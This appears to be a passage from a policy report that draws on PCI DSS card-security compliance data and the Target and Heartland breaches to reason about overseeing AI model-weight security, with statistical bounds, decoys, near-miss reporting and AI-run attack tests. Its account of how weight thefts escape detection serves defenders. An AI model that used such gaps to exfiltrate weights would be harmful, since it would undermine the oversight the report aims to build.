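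The thieves who breached Target took at least 40 million card numbers and personal information on up to 110 million people, according to Orrick's *Insurers obligated to indemnify retailer’s payment card claims following data breach* (2022), which describes the retailer without naming it. Target later told investors that the card networks' forensic investigator claimed the company had not been compliant at the time of the breach.

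Target agreed to pay up to $67 million to banks that issued Visa cards and about $39 million to those that issued Mastercards. Its settlement with consumers cost $17 million, according to Orrick. By early 2017, Target put its total costs from the breach at $292 million, of which insurance had covered $90 million. In 2022, a federal court in Minnesota ordered two insurers to cover what Target owed the banks for replacing customers' cards.

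Two banks sued Trustwave, which they said had assessed Target, but soon dropped the case. No court examined whether the September certificate had been wrong or whether the controls had failed after the assessor left.

### The claim that no compliant company has been breached

A Visa executive said after the Heartland breach that no company had yet been found compliant at the time it was breached. Verizon, which both assesses companies and investigates breaches, made a similar claim about its own investigations in 2017, according to Information Security Buzz.

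Heartland and Target disprove the claim if "compliant" means that a company had passed its latest assessment. The claim's defenders mean that the company was meeting every requirement on the day of the theft. Usually nobody checks that until after the breach, when the investigator already knows that something went wrong and has a strong reason to look for it.

PCI DSS also has so many requirements that most companies will be violating at least one at any given time. Suppose a company has 250 requirements to meet and meets each one 99.5% of the time. If lapses happen independently, it will meet all 250 at once only 29% of the time (0.995²⁵⁰). An investigator who checked everything on a random day would have a 71% chance of finding a violation, whether or not there had been a breach.

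For some requirements, the breach itself is nearly enough to prove a violation. eWeek quotes a Verizon researcher as saying that only 8.4% of companies with a confirmed breach met the logging and monitoring requirement. But an investigator will seldom conclude that monitoring was adequate if thieves copied card numbers for months without anyone noticing.

The claim is therefore close to circular. If every breach leads to a finding of non-compliance, no breach can count as evidence against it. It has some truth, because investigators often find real faults on the route the thieves took, such as Heartland's connections between networks. A fault that existed when the assessor visited points to a bad assessment, and one that appeared later points to poor upkeep. A breach without any violation would mean the standard needed work, but the industry will seldom conclude this if its investigators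 always find a violation.

The card brands could test the claim by sending the same forensic team to similar companies that had not been breached. If the team found violations at all 50 breached companies and at 47 of 50 unbreached ones, the claim would be almost no evidence that compliance prevents breaches. If it found violations at only 15 of the unbreached companies, compliance would look much more valuable.

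### How many companies stay compliant

Verizon's figures come closest to such a comparison. Since 2010, Verizon has published reports on card security with data from interim assessments, which take place some months before a company's final yearly assessment. Nearly all the companies in the latest report had passed an assessment before. The table combines that report's figures with earlier ones from eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) and Digital Transactions. The last column gives the average share of controls that companies were missing.

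| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check | Controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% | – |
| 2013 | 11.1% | – |
| 2014 | 20% | – |
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Despite the fall to 14.3%, the average company in 2023 was missing fewer controls than in any year from 2015 to 2019. Many companies seem to have been failing on a few items. Verizon suggests that the work of moving to version 4 of the standard distracted them. The series ends with version 3.2.1, and Verizon says it is too early to tell whether version 4 will do better.

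The sample has also shrunk. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* described a database of about 2,400 reports that grew by about 400 a year. The number of requirements checked in the latest edition implies only about 65 reports for 2023 and 35 for 2022, so the 14.3% for 2023 is roughly nine companies. Even if the reports were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 25% in 2023 and from 19% to 49% in 2022.

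The data came from clients of six assessor firms, including Verizon. Verizon warns that its sample is biased, and it does not know what share of the world's assessments it has seen. It considers some of the 2021 results too unreliable to use.

Subject to those limits, the 2023 figure suggests that about 86% of ordinary companies would fail a full check on an average day, so finding a violation at a breached company would not be surprising. In 2016, the year before Verizon made its claim, about 45% of ordinary companies failed. At that rate, a long run of breached companies that all failed would have been unlikely by chance alone, though the difference in how hard investigators look could still explain much of the gap between breached and ordinary companies.

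Regular security testing was the payment-card requirement that companies most often failed, and only 47.6% fully met it in 2023. The share that kept a proper inventory of the systems in scope fell from 82.9% to 72.3% in a year. A weight audit would depend heavily on both testing and inventory, and an AI developer's systems change faster than most merchants' do, so an overseer should probably check both between the yearly audits.

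### Whether the standard reduces theft

The PCI Security Standards Council's chief technology officer said in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* that the standards help businesses prevent attacks when they implement and maintain them properly. This may well be true, but there seems to be no public study comparing breach rates at similar companies with and without compliance. Mitch and colleagues also lacked the public data to tell which of the regimes they examined produced the best security.

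The card brands could do much better, because they know which merchants passed and which later lost data. Suppose 2% of merchants without a certificate suffer a breach each year, and certification halves that risk. A study would need to follow about 2,300 certified and 2,300 uncertified merchants for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to use the compliance status recorded before any breach.

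Well-run companies may both pass assessments and suffer fewer breaches for other reasons, such as having better staff. A study could reduce this problem by comparing merchants just above the six-million-transaction threshold for a full assessment with those just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Few merchants are that close to the threshold, so the card brands would have to pool many years of data from many countries.

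A study would also have to separate the effects of the standard from those of changes in payment technology. According to Cheney, Heartland considered end-to-end encryption, tokens and chip cards after its breach, and chose encryption. A merchant that adopted all three would lose less to thieves even if PCI DSS and its assessments did not exist.

Many card thieves moved from physical shops to websites, which suggests that chips and encryption provided much of the protection in shops. A chip protects a card in a shop but does nothing when a customer types the number into a website. If the standard had been the main obstacle, stealing card data should have become harder in both places. Verizon cites a count by the security firm Recorded Future of 9,290 online shop domains infected with card-stealing code at some point in 2022. The shift is only rough evidence, because online shopping also grew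 and gave thieves more to steal there.

Visa (2026) says that stronger payment security is pushing criminals towards scams that persuade people to make the payments themselves, but it does not say how much of that security comes from PCI DSS. The standard deserves some credit for the technology too, because its scoping rules reward merchants that stop holding card numbers.

### Why a weight theft could stay hidden

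Card issuers can detect stolen card data from fraudulent charges, but nobody can detect stolen weights that way. A state that stole a model could run it on its own computers to write malware or speed up its research, and none of this use would appear on the developer's bill. The developer would still have its own copy and could keep serving customers.

Some thefts would become known. A thief might publish the weights, or sell access to a model whose answers looked suspiciously similar to the original's. A defector or an intelligence agency might reveal the theft. But the thieves who most worry governments have the strongest reasons to keep their thefts secret, so the known cases would give a misleading picture of who steals models and how.

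Even if a theft of model weights were discovered, it might be too late to investigate. PCI DSS requires companies to keep their logs for at least a year, which suits a crime that banks usually notice within months. If a stolen model surfaced after three years, those logs could be gone. A developer should therefore keep its records of access to a model's weights for as long as a stolen copy would be dangerous.

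A late discovery would also help less than it does with stolen cards. A developer that learned of a theft could fix the fault and warn the government, but it could not cancel the stolen copy the way an issuer cancels a card. It also could not easily add up the losses, because there would be no fraudulent transactions to count. An enforcer that wanted to make the developer pay for the harm, as the card brands do with merchants, would have no loss figure to start from.

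### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that five developers have gone six years without a known theft of weights, a total of 30 developer-years. To judge how strongly this record suggests that their security works, assume for now that every theft would become known and that each developer has the same chance, *p*, of having its weights stolen in any year. The probability of 30 developer-years without a theft is then (1 − *p*)³⁰.

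The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, divides 3 by the number of clean years and gives nearly the same answer, 10%. The record is therefore compatible with a risk of almost one in ten per developer per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the five developers would have its weights stolen in the coming year is about 39%.

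The 9.5% figure is only an upper bound, and the true risk could be far lower. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 clean developer-years, or 60 years for each of the five developers. A study of whether certification halves the risk, with the numbers used for merchants, would take the five developers more than 900 years.

The bound rises quickly if some thefts go undetected, because the 30 years are then only free of *known* thefts.

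| Share of thefts that someone would detect | Upper bound on the yearly risk per developer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 10% | 95% |

If people would detect only one theft in ten, the clean record rules out almost nothing. The calculation also treats every year alike. Attackers using current AI models are more capable than those of six years ago, so the early years provide little evidence about the present.

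The card industry has far more breach data than an overseer of weight security would have. If 25 of 1,250 large merchants reported a breach in one year, the card brands could estimate the yearly risk at 2%, with a plausible range of about 1.3% to 3%. They could see within a few years whether a new rule had made a large difference. The overseer would have to judge its rules mostly by other kinds of evidence.

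### Incident reports and near misses

Developers could report incidents short of theft, such as an engineer copying weights to an unapproved machine or a contractor's account accessing a server without authorization. Illinois's reporting duty is too narrow to produce many such reports.

Heartland's experience suggests how assessors might share what they learn about attacks. Carr thought assessors and forensic firms kept this knowledge to themselves, partly to protect their clients' privacy and partly to compete. Heartland helped set up a council in which payment processors shared information about threats under a confidentiality agreement. According to Cheney, its members soon handled about 85% of the industry's processed transactions. Carr suggested that assessors could do something similar if they removed clients' names and shared only the methods of attack. With five AI developers, removing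 the name would do little to hide which one was attacked, so participants would have to rely more on the confidentiality agreement.

In US aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports promptly. A weight-security overseer could offer developers the same protection for near misses, but not for thefts.

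Near misses are more common than thefts, so an overseer could learn from them sooner. Suppose a thief has to get a working login, export the weights and avoid the alarm, and reports and tests show that these barriers fail 10%, 5% and 20% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in 1,000 attempts (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2). But a skilled attacker looks for one weakness that defeats several barriers. An administrator's account, for example, might be able to both export the weights and switch off the alarm.

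The number of reports can also be misleading, because a developer that installs better monitoring will find more near misses. If an overseer punished it for the increase, that would discourage other developers from looking for them. Overseers would learn more by tracking how long each fault lasted and whether the developer found it before an outsider did.

### Decoys and repeated attacks

The developer could put a decoy, such as a convincing but worthless checkpoint, where a thief might look. No employee or program would have any reason to open it, so every attempt would be worth investigating. A more ambitious decoy would be a working but harmless model trained to give a few distinctive answers. If those answers appeared in somebody else's product, the developer would know that a thief had got into its systems. This would not expose a thief who used the model privately, and an insider might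 know which files were fake.

Drills can measure what share of thefts the developer would detect, a figure needed to calculate the risk from the clean record. Suppose testers make 20 attempts over a year to copy a dummy file, without warning the security team, and the team catches 18. The detection rate is 90%, with a plausible range of about 68% to 99%. If the rate had stayed within that range throughout the 30 developer-years, the upper bound on the yearly risk of theft would be between 10% and 14%. A state would be harder to catch than the testers, so even the lower end of the detection range may be too high.

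Attack tests provide data much faster than waiting for years without a theft. Thirty failed attempts on a developer's network would give the same 9.5% upper bound, though per attempt, and a developer could arrange them in months. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 in AISI's test, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000. If all of them failed, the upper bound would be about 1% per attempt. An attacker with a 1% chance each time would still have an 18% chance of getting in at least once in 20 tries.

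The 300 attempts would be weaker evidence than 300 independent ones, because the same model may overlook the same weakness every time. Ten attempts each by several different models and human teams might be better evidence than hundreds by one model. The results would also apply only to the network as it was during the tests. After a large change, such as a new data centre or a new way of serving the model, the developer would have to restart the count of attempts.
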